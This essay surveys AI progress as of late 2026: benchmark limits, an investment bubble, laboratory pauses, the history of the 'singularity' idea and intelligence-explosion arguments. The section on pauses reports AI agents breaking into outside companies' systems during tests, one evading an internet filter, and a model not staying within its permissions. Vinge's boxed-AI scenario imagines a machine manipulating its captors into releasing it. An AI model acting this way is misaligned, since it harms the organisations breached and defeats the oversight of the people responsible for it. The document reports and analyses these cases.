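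Epoch's index could rise steadily while what people can do with the models grows at a slowing or quickening rate, because a point on the index is not a fixed amount of usefulness. METR's horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, a success rate too low for many jobs. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut recent values by up to 20%. In May it warned that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably, so the horizon can't show whether progress has slowed since the spring of 2026.

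METR's problem is common. Every benchmark has a maximum score, so results follow something like a logistic curve even if the models keep improving. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of research-level mathematics problems, the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the tier exhausted. Other benchmarks fail because they contain mistakes. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions. Someone looking only at the scores might have mistaken the test's errors for a limit on the models.

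High scores can mislead in the other direction if a model has seen similar questions in training. Haigh tested this in 2024 with the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about whether to switch doors on a game show. ChatGPT solved the standard version. Haigh then made six small changes, each of which removed any advantage in switching, and ChatGPT recommended switching every time, even when the host had already opened a door to reveal the car.

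This was good evidence against the model of that year, and a reason to prefer tests with unfamiliar problems. One such test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into small game-like worlds without telling it the rules. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% for the models available when the test launched in March 2026. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory of the game. Memorising puzzles can't easily explain this rise, although laboratories may well have trained their models on similar games.

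Most leading sceptics don't claim that scores have stopped rising. Marcus disputed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached human-level general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, still holds that large language models are "not a viable path" to that level. He could be right even if scores keep improving, just as Dreyfus's climber makes real progress up the tree. But his view implies that progress on some important abilities will level off, and as models pass more kinds of test, fewer abilities remain for which this could be true. The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", which people will soon be able to check.

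One argument for such a slowdown is that training runs may become too expensive. A speaker in *What happens if we have another AI winter* estimates that the largest training run of 2020 cost $3–5 million, and that the cost grew about 300-fold over the next five years. Another increase of that size would bring the cost of a single run to $500 billion in 2030, more than technology companies could afford. The speaker concludes that unless AI has transformed the economy by then, progress will at least taper off. This could happen even if no one lost faith in AI, because spending would only have to grow more slowly, although more efficient methods could make up for some of the difference.

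### Whether the money could run out

In the 1960s and 1970s, AI relied on so few state funders that a few officials could badly damage the field. Commercial success changed that. Muehlhauser quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued in the mid-2010s that once AI products were good enough to sell, even small improvements were worth large sums, which attracted more investment. Russell thought industry had probably invested more in the previous five years than governments had since the field began.

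The sums are now far larger. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, much of it for data centres. AI companies also earn far more from customers than expert-system companies ever did. In August 2026, *The Business Times* reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, and a source told Reuters that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. Together, these revenues equal only about a seventh of what the four large companies planned to spend, so the boom still depends on investors who expect much more revenue later.

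By late 2026 some of those investors had become nervous. In Bank of America's November survey, a record net 38% of fund managers said companies were investing too much in AI, and 52% expected at least one of the largest infrastructure providers to announce a spending cut within six months. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*, reports these figures and welcomes the scepticism. He helps companies adopt AI for a living, and says many bought chatbot licences with no plan for using them.

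The American S&P 500 index had already fallen 11.6% from its peak of 6 October, according to Fakti's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains*, which retells a *Wall Street Journal* analysis. In the dot-com crash, the index had fallen nearly 15% from its peak by the end of 2000. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, was down 48% from its high for the year. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had risen more than fourfold and then fallen back to about their original price. James Mackintosh of the *Journal* said a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers had burst, but that it was too early to tell whether the larger AI bubble was also deflating.

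According to the bubble argument, companies are building more than their customers will pay for. Fakti cites estimates from Axios that technology companies could spend up to $7 trillion on infrastructure by 2030, against revenue forecasts of at most $3.6 trillion. If falling share prices make it harder to borrow, companies postpone data centres, chipmakers lose orders, and their shares fall again.

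NDTV Profit's *The AI Trade is Done* (2026) adds that circular financing among AI companies could spread trouble at Nvidia quickly, and predicts that funding will dry up in 2027. It also concedes that the industry's earnings have risen sharply and that share valuations are moderate, unlike in a purely speculative boom. But if much of the earnings comes from AI companies buying from one another with borrowed or invested money, those earnings could disappear along with the funding.

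Investors can lose heavily on a technology that succeeds. Haigh gives the example of American railways, which transformed the country while their European backers paid for far more track than it needed. J. P. Morgan later made a fortune by consolidating the struggling companies. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Its sales and profits are now higher, but it is no longer among the fifty most valuable. The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026) quotes the investor and writer Ruchir Sharma, who expects damage from an AI bust to be "severe but not permanent", with the technology moving forward as the speculation fades.

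A fall in share prices alone is not a winter, and in November 2026 the spending cut that fund managers expected was still a forecast. Even if the four large companies halved their planned spending of $725 billion, which would meet the forum post's threshold for a winter, they would still spend about $360 billion a year, not far below their 2025 level.

A collapse in AI funding might slow technical progress more than it did in the 1990s. Researchers then could make progress with modest budgets on ordinary computers. The most capable models now come from companies that spend enormous sums on training, and these models would probably improve more slowly if that spending fell by half. But the data centres would still exist after a bust, and researchers might be able to rent them cheaply. The 1990s winter is therefore some evidence that research can survive a collapse in funding, but it is a poor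 guide to how fast the leading models would improve afterwards.

### Pauses that the laboratories chose

In the summer and autumn of 2026, some laboratories deliberately slowed their own work. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, after its models had breached outside organisations during tests.

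On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet during training. The company said it would pause training and some other uses of its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

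An outsider who looked only at released models could easily mistake a pause like this for a stall, since the best public score would stop rising in either case. In a stall, researchers want to go faster but lack the methods, computers or money, whereas OpenAI stopped because its models had done things that it could not reliably prevent. One can tell the two apart by checking whether other companies' models are still improving, and whether the laboratory that paused catches up once it resumes.

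A pause of a few weeks is too short to count as a stall, but a long one could count if enough laboratories joined in. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed. If their companies and competitors slowed down for years, technical progress would stall for a reason that played no part in the earlier booms and busts. Forecasters can't judge from past winters how likely that is, because it depends on agreements between companies and governments, and on how the next models behave.

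## What "singularity" meant to the people who first used it

People who think advanced AI would transform society often call the transformation the singularity. Writers have used the word for different claims since the 1950s, and evidence for one of those claims may be irrelevant to the others.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, as 1/*x* does when *x* is zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in a 1958 tribute to his friend John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam did not mention intelligent machines or give a date in this passage.

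Vinge first wrote about the singularity in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to his own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He meant something narrower than Ulam did. In his 1993 essay, Vinge quoted Ulam's passage but thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he expected people to pile up technical riches they could never properly absorb, an idea he took from the biologist Gunther Stent's 1969 book on the end of progress.

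Kurzweil uses the word in a sense closer to von Neumann's. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he describes a future period in which technology changes so quickly and deeply that it permanently transforms human life. He expects superhuman machines too, but as one stage of an acceleration that began long before computers.

None of the three requires anything to become infinite. Vinge explained in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) that he chose the word because some regularity is lost at a singularity. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counts nine meanings in circulation and finds hardly anyone who believes in literally infinite progress. One of the nine, almost the opposite of Kurzweil's, places the singularity at the midpoint of a logistic curve, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow.

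### Which futures would count

Sandberg credits Bostrom with separating the three main claims in 1998: that progress becomes extremely fast, which Bostrom called "verticality", that superintelligence arrives, and that nobody can predict what happens afterwards. Bostrom wondered whether, if the first two came true and the third did not, we should say that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge had described it wrongly. He considered this a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another.

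A few imagined futures show how far the claims can come apart.

| Imagined future | Very fast progress | Superintelligence | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human scientists with ordinary tools make a century's worth of inventions in five years | Yes | No | In part |
| A machine surpasses everyone, but the economy takes a century to adapt to it | No | Yes | In part |
| A superintelligence rebuilds industry in a year, much as people had forecast | Yes | Yes | No |
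| People merge into shared superhuman minds while the economy grows slightly faster than before | No | Yes | Yes |
| A nuclear war leaves the survivors unable to guess what the next decade will bring | No | No | Yes |

Von Neumann and Kurzweil could call the first future a singularity, but Vinge could not. The second meets Vinge's essential condition, although he expected much faster change. Unpredictability can't be enough by itself, since an ordinary catastrophe, as in the last row, would then qualify.

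In a 1998 email discussion of Vinge's idea, Damien Sullivan described shared minds. He imagined people dissolving into a soup of thinking abilities while an economist noticed only a modest rise in national income. Vinge had already written something similar. Finney (1998) pointed out in the same discussion that the singularity in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* seems to come from a telepathy-like technology that joins people into a group mind, without advanced AI. Vinge's sense of "singularity" therefore requires superhuman intelligence, but not necessarily in a computer.

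In a 2007 article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted singularity discussions into three schools, called accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. People usually assign Vinge to the event horizon school, which stresses unpredictability, even though he put superhuman intelligence first.

Other writers avoided the word. In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says his book is not about the "miscellaneous notions" that people group under it. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) avoided it because readers associate it with claims they did not want to defend, such as the claim that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, will continue indefinitely.

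### Vinge's essay

Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Engineers build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than any person.
- A large computer network, together with its users, becomes a superhuman mind.
- People become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent themselves.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

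Vinge was more confident because he saw several routes, and an obstacle on one might not block the others. But he noted that the first three all depend largely on better computer hardware, so they could easily fail together.

Vinge thought the third route, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably much easier than building an AI from nothing, because human evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He suggested, among other things, letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. The world champion Garry Kasparov tried this in 1998, and for some years good teams beat programs playing alone. The programs then improved until human partners added little. Intelligence amplification has also been the slower route so far. The large advances since 2012 have come from training neural networks, while brain implants are still mainly experimental aids for patients.

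Vinge compared the change he expected to the rise of humankind. Natural selection tests an innovation by letting animals live or die with it, which takes generations. People can imagine the results of an idea and drop a bad one in minutes, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines could run such trials faster still and use some to design better machines. Vinge concluded that people were entering a period as different from the human past as humans are from other animals.

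The analogy makes a large change plausible, but it can't show how fast the change would happen. An engineer with a good idea still has to build and test it, and thinking faster doesn't speed up physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set.

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-level mind running at high speed. A "strongly superhuman" mind is better in some deeper way, which he could describe only by asking whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight.

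Vinge worried about even the weak kind. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Three years of planning by the prisoner would seem to the captors like about a minute and a half, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Drexler had also suggested building rules into the machine's mind. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competitors would prefer to build machines without them.

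Vinge believed that no law could prevent the singularity if it was technically possible, because any country that held back would leave the advantage to others. This is probably too strong. Governments have kept some technologies rare for decades, including human cloning, though none offered as large an advantage as he expected from superhuman intelligence.

The outcomes Vinge considered ranged from human extinction to a golden age with something close to immortality. He found even the good ones unsettling because people's ideas of good and evil assume separate minds that exchange a little information through speech, and strongly superhuman minds might copy, merge and divide parts of themselves.

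### Vinge's dates and the signs to watch

Platt was right to complain that people had been making such claims for thirty years, and Vinge did not defend the earlier forecasts. He answered by giving fixed dates, including 2030, because a forecast of "within thirty years" can be pushed back every year and never be proved wrong.

His own essay contains both kinds of forecast. The thirty years given in its abstract ended in 2023 without a superhuman mind. In the main text, he wrote that he would be surprised if one appeared before 2005 or after 2030. None appeared before 2005. In late 2026, with about four years left until the end of 2030, researchers still disagree about whether any model has reached even the human level. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued for a slightly later limit, the first third of this century.

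Someone who shared Vinge's confidence in 1993 should have lost some of it by now, just because time has passed. Suppose a forecaster put 5% on a date before 2005, spread 90% evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030, and left 5% for later or never. By the end of 2026, 22 of those years will have passed. The remaining four hold about 14% of the original probability, against 5% for later or never, so the chance of missing the window will have risen to about 27%. If the forecaster had started with 75% on the window and 20% on later or never, that chance would be about 63%. These figures leave out how quickly AI has improved in the last few years, which is a reason to think a date within the window is more likely.

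Vinge said that a levelling-off of hardware in the early 2000s would be a sign that the singularity was not coming. One way to check this is with the TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by how many arithmetic operations they perform per second on a standard problem.

| Period | Fastest computer at the start | Fastest computer at the end | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 to June 2005 | 60 billion | 137 trillion | 13 months |
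| June 2005 to June 2013 | 137 trillion | 34 quadrillion | 12 months |
| June 2013 to November 2024 | 34 quadrillion | 1.7 quintillion | 24 months |

Growth slowed only after 2013, but continued. The list overstates how much individual chips have improved, because supercomputer owners also buy more chips.

One measure of hardware performance did level off when Vinge said it might. The clock speed of desktop processors, the number of steps they take each second, rose from about 60 million in 1993 to 3.8 billion in 2004. Twenty years later, the fastest ran at only about 6 billion. The main cause was heat, whereas Vinge had expected chip designs to become too complex for engineers to manage. Chips kept getting more complex, from about 125 million transistors on a desktop processor in 2004 to 80 billion on an Nvidia AI chip in 2022.

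So Vinge's sign did not appear in the form he meant, but this is only weak evidence that the singularity is coming. For most of the time since 1993, engineers improved hardware using design software that nobody would call intelligent, so hardware could evidently keep improving for decades whether or not superhuman intelligence was on its way.

By 1998 Vinge worried more about software. In *Singularity*, an email ranking the possible outcomes, Vinge (1998) put a very sudden singularity first. He put no singularity at all second, because programmers might never get "beyond software engineering" and would fail to manage complexity. He also imagined a law under which every tenfold improvement in hardware improved software by only the same fixed amount.

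Vinge suggested watching how people built the largest systems. If they kept specifying every step, he would bet on that law. If they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology, the singularity was probably on its way. He thought that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in biological terms. AlexNet won its image competition fourteen years later, and developers now train the leading AI models instead of writing out their rules. Vinge's second sign was much better than his first. Engineers got past an obstacle he took seriously, though trained systems could still level off below superhuman intelligence.

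### The 1998 exchange about unpredictability

The ranking came near the end of a debate organised by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson (1998) explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he wanted the idea examined more closely than usual. He invited 34 people to comment in writing. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped technology would overcome human limits.

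Minsky, Moravec and Good were among those who did not send comments, and many of those who did were science-fiction writers or futurists. Vinge noticed that few of them questioned whether human-level machines were possible, the objection he usually met elsewhere. The exchange is therefore weak evidence about whether such machines are possible, but it was a good test of Vinge's ideas about what would follow from them.

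Critics most often objected to Vinge's claim that the future after the singularity would be unpredictable. He had written that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", and that their most careful extrapolations now led to the unknowable. Bostrom called this a very strong claim, because it denied that people could know anything useful about the world after the singularity. If that were true, nobody could tell whether an action taken today would make that world better or worse, so there would be no reason to prefer one way of building a superintelligence to another.

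Vinge's essay conflicts with such a strong claim. He compared people to someone about to start an avalanche, who can choose how to set it off even if the right nudge is hard to identify. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defends a weaker view, that people can be sure the changes will be profound without knowing the details, and so have reason to act urgently. But choosing what to do still requires some idea of which actions would help.

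An unwelcome consequence does not make a claim false, however, and the future might really be impossible to steer. The critics also needed examples of things that people could predict:

- Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also thought people could forecast much of its behaviour from the values its creators gave it, unless they made a serious mistake.
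- Michael Nielsen, a physicist, pointed out that a prediction only has to make some outcomes likelier than others. Even a dominant AI, he thought, would almost certainly be unable to send signals faster than light.
- Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all. People can, so they should be able to grasp at least the general nature of a cleverer mind.

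Bostrom's second example has held up poorly. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after models did things the companies did not want, so the mistakes he treated as an exception may turn out to be normal.

People facing superhuman minds were often compared to insects facing people. In Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), a selection of the emails, Hal Finney replied that insects predict people rather well in the ways that matter to them. Butterflies flee from large animals, and lice and cockroaches thrive around humans. But those instincts come from long experience of large animals, and Finney chose species that survived. The dodo's instincts had also served it well until sailors landed on Mauritius. Finney's examples show that a simple mind can predict some of what a cleverer one does, but they give little reason to expect that people would predict the important parts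 correctly the first time.

In his email of 16 September, Vinge retreated to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that this left the form of the later world entirely open, and that he enjoyed speculating about it. He still had a hunch that the stronger claim was true, but admitted he had no decisive argument for it.

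In an email of 7 September, Hanson (1998, *Singularity*) had already found the new wording about unpredictability hard to object to. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman machines might appear and remake the world, given a billion years. He considered Vinge's view radical because it held that this would happen within decades and then take only a few years, and he wanted an argument for that speed.

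He did not get one that satisfied him, and on 16 September he gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle", as Finney and colleagues record. He had decided that by "singularity" Vinge just meant that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about dates and speed were not part of the concept. Hanson was right that Vinge gave something up by retreating from "unknowable", a bold claim, to "less understandable", a modest one that nearly everyone in the debate could accept. The modest claim is still useful, because it gives a reason to distrust detailed stories about life after superintelligence while leaving room for trying to influence it.

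Two other participants questioned whether the singularity was an event at all. One of them, Michael Lorrey, called it a horizon that recedes as people approach, since improved minds would see further ahead. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman might experience it that way, but he doubted that they would still be the same person. He thought saying so would be as odd as calling a child an improved embryo.

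Sullivan argued that the singularity had already happened. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet companies build them, so in his view companies are superintelligences. Vinge recalled hearing a similar idea at an AI conference in 1982, from an audience member who thought the singularity had happened centuries ago. Companies outperform any individual at work that people can divide up, but they have much less of an advantage at other tasks. In 1999, for example, Kasparov won a chess game against a team of about 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet with expert advice. Companies don't meet the definition of superintelligence used here, which covers nearly every field.

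### The comparison with religion

Several participants worried that the idea appealed to people for the wrong reasons. The science-fiction writer David Brin placed it in a long line of hopes for human transcendence. People once sought transcendence through prayer or moral discipline, and in the last century through Marxism, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies. He noticed that people with such hopes often had contempt for the society around them. Yet Brin thought a singularity was highly likely, partly because he found the alternative, destruction by ever more widely available weapons, too awful to accept. This is the kind of wishful thinking he was warning against, since an awful future can still happen.

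Sandberg worried that the idea cut discussion short. People would say that nobody can predict anything after the singularity and stop thinking there, much as a believer might by appealing to the will of God. He also thought that treating the singularity as destiny made people feel helpless. This objection applies mainly to the strong form of unpredictability and is much weaker against Vinge's later wording.

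Vinge suspected himself of the same bias. He told Brin that he had probably come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need. When Yudkowsky argued that the singularity was both good and practically inevitable, Vinge admitted how much he wanted to agree, but noted that many successful ideologies had combined those two claims, whether or not they were true. Yudkowsky wrote a parody in the style of the King James Bible in which the singularity appears to a mathematician, an economist and a programmer, and each understands it in terms of his own profession.

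Outside critics have been blunter. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* mentions Yudkowsky's beliefs alongside a prominent geneticist's belief that Jesus rose from the dead, and calls both preposterous.

The resemblance is real, but it bears on why people believe the claim, not on whether superhuman machines are possible or what they would do. People can believe something true for bad reasons. In 1913 H. G. Wells wrote a novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's cities and a wiser society rises from the ruins. The plot is an apocalypse followed by paradise, yet atomic bombs proved possible, though the paradise did not follow.

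The comparison does justify giving less weight to enthusiasm. If people are drawn to stories of transcendence, many would believe in a singularity whether or not one was coming, so the number of believers is weak evidence about the odds. The comparison is also a reason to watch how believers respond when a prediction fails, since some religious groups that set a date for the end of the world chose a new one when it passed. Vinge died in 2024, so if 2030 passes without superhuman intelligence, his readers will have to decide whether to change the theory or just the date.

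## The argument that machines would improve themselves ever faster

In 1998 Hanson wanted to know why superhuman machines should transform the world within a few years of arriving. The usual answer is an argument that I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, published in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. His argument runs as follows:

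1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is better at it than any person.
3. The machine can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer still, so the process repeats.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. The longer passage that Vinge quotes includes a condition, that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Good expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess how later ones would work, since machines would design them.

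The third step is weaker than it looks because large teams build AI systems. A machine could outdo every member of a team and still design worse machines than the team does together. A better designer could presumably improve on a machine that one person built, but Good's conclusion requires a machine, or many copies of it, that can outdo the whole team.

The fourth step leaves out how large each improvement is and how long it takes, so even an endless series of better machines could add up to very little improvement.

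### The growth equation

Let *I* stand for how good the machines are at designing machines, and suppose they improve at a rate proportional to *I* raised to some power *r*:

d*I*/d*t* = *k* × *I*^*r*

The exponent *r* measures how strongly ability feeds back into further progress. Dividing both sides by *I* gives the percentage growth rate, *k* × *I*^(*r* − 1). If *r* is 1, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, the machines keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. If *r* is above 1, every improvement raises the percentage rate and growth is hyperbolic, meaning that *I* reaches infinity at a finite date.

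In the table, *I* starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year.

| *r* | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 4.00 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 2.59 | 6.19 | 58 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 7.39 | 148 |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 2.87 | 9.31 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 2.00 | infinite | | |

When *r* is above 1, the curve reaches infinity after 10 ÷ (*r* − 1) years, which is 10 years for *r* = 2 and 100 years for *r* = 1.1. The rows for 0.9 and 1.1 are hard to tell apart for the first ten years, though. If *r* were 0.9, there would be no explosion, but there would still be a 58-fold improvement in fifty years.

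### Whether faster machines mean faster progress

One version of the argument relies on speed alone. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes it in *The Singularity* (2010) from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, as the designers experience time. Once machines do the designing, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. After ten doublings, with about a day and a half of the four years left, the machines are 1,024 times as fast as at the start.

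This works only if every part of the cycle speeds up. Suppose each generation also spends three months in a chip factory, and quicker thinking can't shorten that time. Ten generations then take six and a half years, and each later one takes slightly over three months. Speed would still double about four times a year. That is very fast, but it is exponential growth, so speed never becomes infinite.

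In an email of 7 September 1998, Hanson doubted that progress depends on processor speed in this way, as he took Vinge to be claiming, and gave two counterexamples. Over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, human progress accelerated greatly while brains ran at the same speed. In the century since, computers had become much faster, but the rate of progress had not increased much.

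In an exchange recorded by Finney and colleagues, Finney replied that computers might not yet have enough power to make a difference. If their capacity kept growing, he said, they would account for most of the world's combined human and machine thinking power within a few decades. Hanson thought this plausible but worked out that it implied a doubling time of perhaps two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge. He added that there had always been far more ideas than people could put into practice.

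Hanson's examples show that faster processors are neither necessary for faster progress nor enough to cause it. They are weaker evidence against Good's argument, because people still did the designing in both. The older example may even support it. If human progress sped up because there were more people and they knew more, machines that can share what they learn and are easy to copy might speed it up again.

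### Whether a better machine designs a proportionately better one

Chalmers reconstructs Good's argument with three premises. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average person. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Soon after that there will be superintelligence, which he defines as at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. "Soon" means within decades, and he allows centuries for the first premise. He qualifies all three with "absent defeaters". A defeater is something that keeps designers from using their abilities, such as a war or a decision to stop.

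Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate. He also argues that if evolution could produce intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on how people build the AI. A perfect simulation of a brain would have human-level intelligence, but making simulations more accurate would not take them beyond that level. If the AI comes from machine learning, as today's leading systems do, researchers can improve the learning method or train for longer. Chalmers calls methods that can be improved in this way "extendible".

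The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could then design one 10% more intelligent than itself. Good took this for granted. Chalmers points out that the argument doesn't need the thesis to hold forever. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 successive gains of 10% are enough to reach it.

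He also describes how it might fail. A 10% gain might lead to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even over infinitely many generations, these gains would compound to only about 21%. If the first generation took two years and each later one took half as long as the last, the series would be over in four years, leaving machines that were enormously faster but only a fifth more intelligent. Chalmers replies that a small gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

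The AI researcher Toby Walsh made this objection in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He thought diminishing returns were normal in AI, where researchers make the easy advances first and then struggle. He also argued that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Many excellent chess players, for example, could not write a chess program.

Chalmers thinks a 10% gain in intelligence is likely to lead to a gain of well over 10% in the next generation. He argues that Turing's brain differed little from an average one, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. The example is shaky because Turing built on decades of work in logic, and engineers in Germany and the United States designed computers at about the same time. Even if it shows that a little extra ability can matter a great deal at one step,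 it can't show that the same will be true thirty steps later, when the easier improvements are gone.

The disagreement is better framed as being about whether machines' design ability grows faster than the difficulty of the design problems. Suppose each generation of machines is 10% better at design than the last, the first takes a year to produce the next, and each new design problem is harder than the last by a fixed percentage.

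| Each problem is harder by | 10 generations take | 20 generations take | 30 generations take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 years | 13 years | 17 years |
| 10% | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| 20% | 15 years | 52 years | 139 years |

In the top row, infinitely many generations fit into 22 years. In the bottom row, each generation takes about 9% longer than the one before, so progress becomes very slow even though every machine is a better designer than its predecessor.

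In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the hypothesis that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He thinks the difficulty of making further improvements will prevent this. He argues that such a strong claim about growth needs strong evidence, and that most of the evidence points the other way. Good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance.

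The best chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year while computers improved exponentially. That progress was linear in rating points but exponential in the odds of winning, because the rating scale is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so a gain of 50 points a year raises them by about 33% a year.

Chalmers anticipated this problem and noted that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. There is no agreed scale for saying that one machine is 10% more intelligent than another, so the proportionality thesis has no settled meaning as it stands. This counts equally against Chalmers's premise and Thorstad's linear gains. The claim of a true runaway is less affected, because a quantity that reaches infinity on a given date also does so on a logarithmic scale.

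Chalmers avoids the problem by leaving intelligence out of the argument. The argument needs only some specific ability that feeds back into itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise along with it. People can test this version of the premise, and AI companies are now in a position to do so. Few people took up the question at the time. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers expressed "a mild disappointment" that none of his commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

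### Whether research gets harder faster than researchers multiply

Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the Dartmouth workshop, had already put numbers on the feedback. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, avoided the problem of comparing a machine with a single person. He started his clock when computing had become cheap enough to begin buying machines equal to the whole community of computer scientists, which he put at several thousand people at most. He used two equations:

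- d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*. Here *c* is the size of the research community, human and artificial, and starts at 1. Each year companies spend *R* on artificial researchers, and *x* is how much computing power a dollar buys.
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* × *c*. The percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Human researchers alone were halving the cost every four years, so *A* is (ln 2) ÷ 4, or 0.173.

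Since *x* grows at the rate *A* × *c* × *x* and *c* at the rate *R* × *x*, dividing one by the other and integrating gives *x* in terms of *c*. Putting that back into the first equation leaves

d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2

Once *c* is large, the squared term dominates, giving the runaway case with *r* = 2. Solomonoff calculated that *c* reaches infinity in 4.6 years if one year's spending at the starting price would buy the equivalent of the whole human community (*R* = 1). With a tenth of the spending it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because falling computing prices offset much of the cut.

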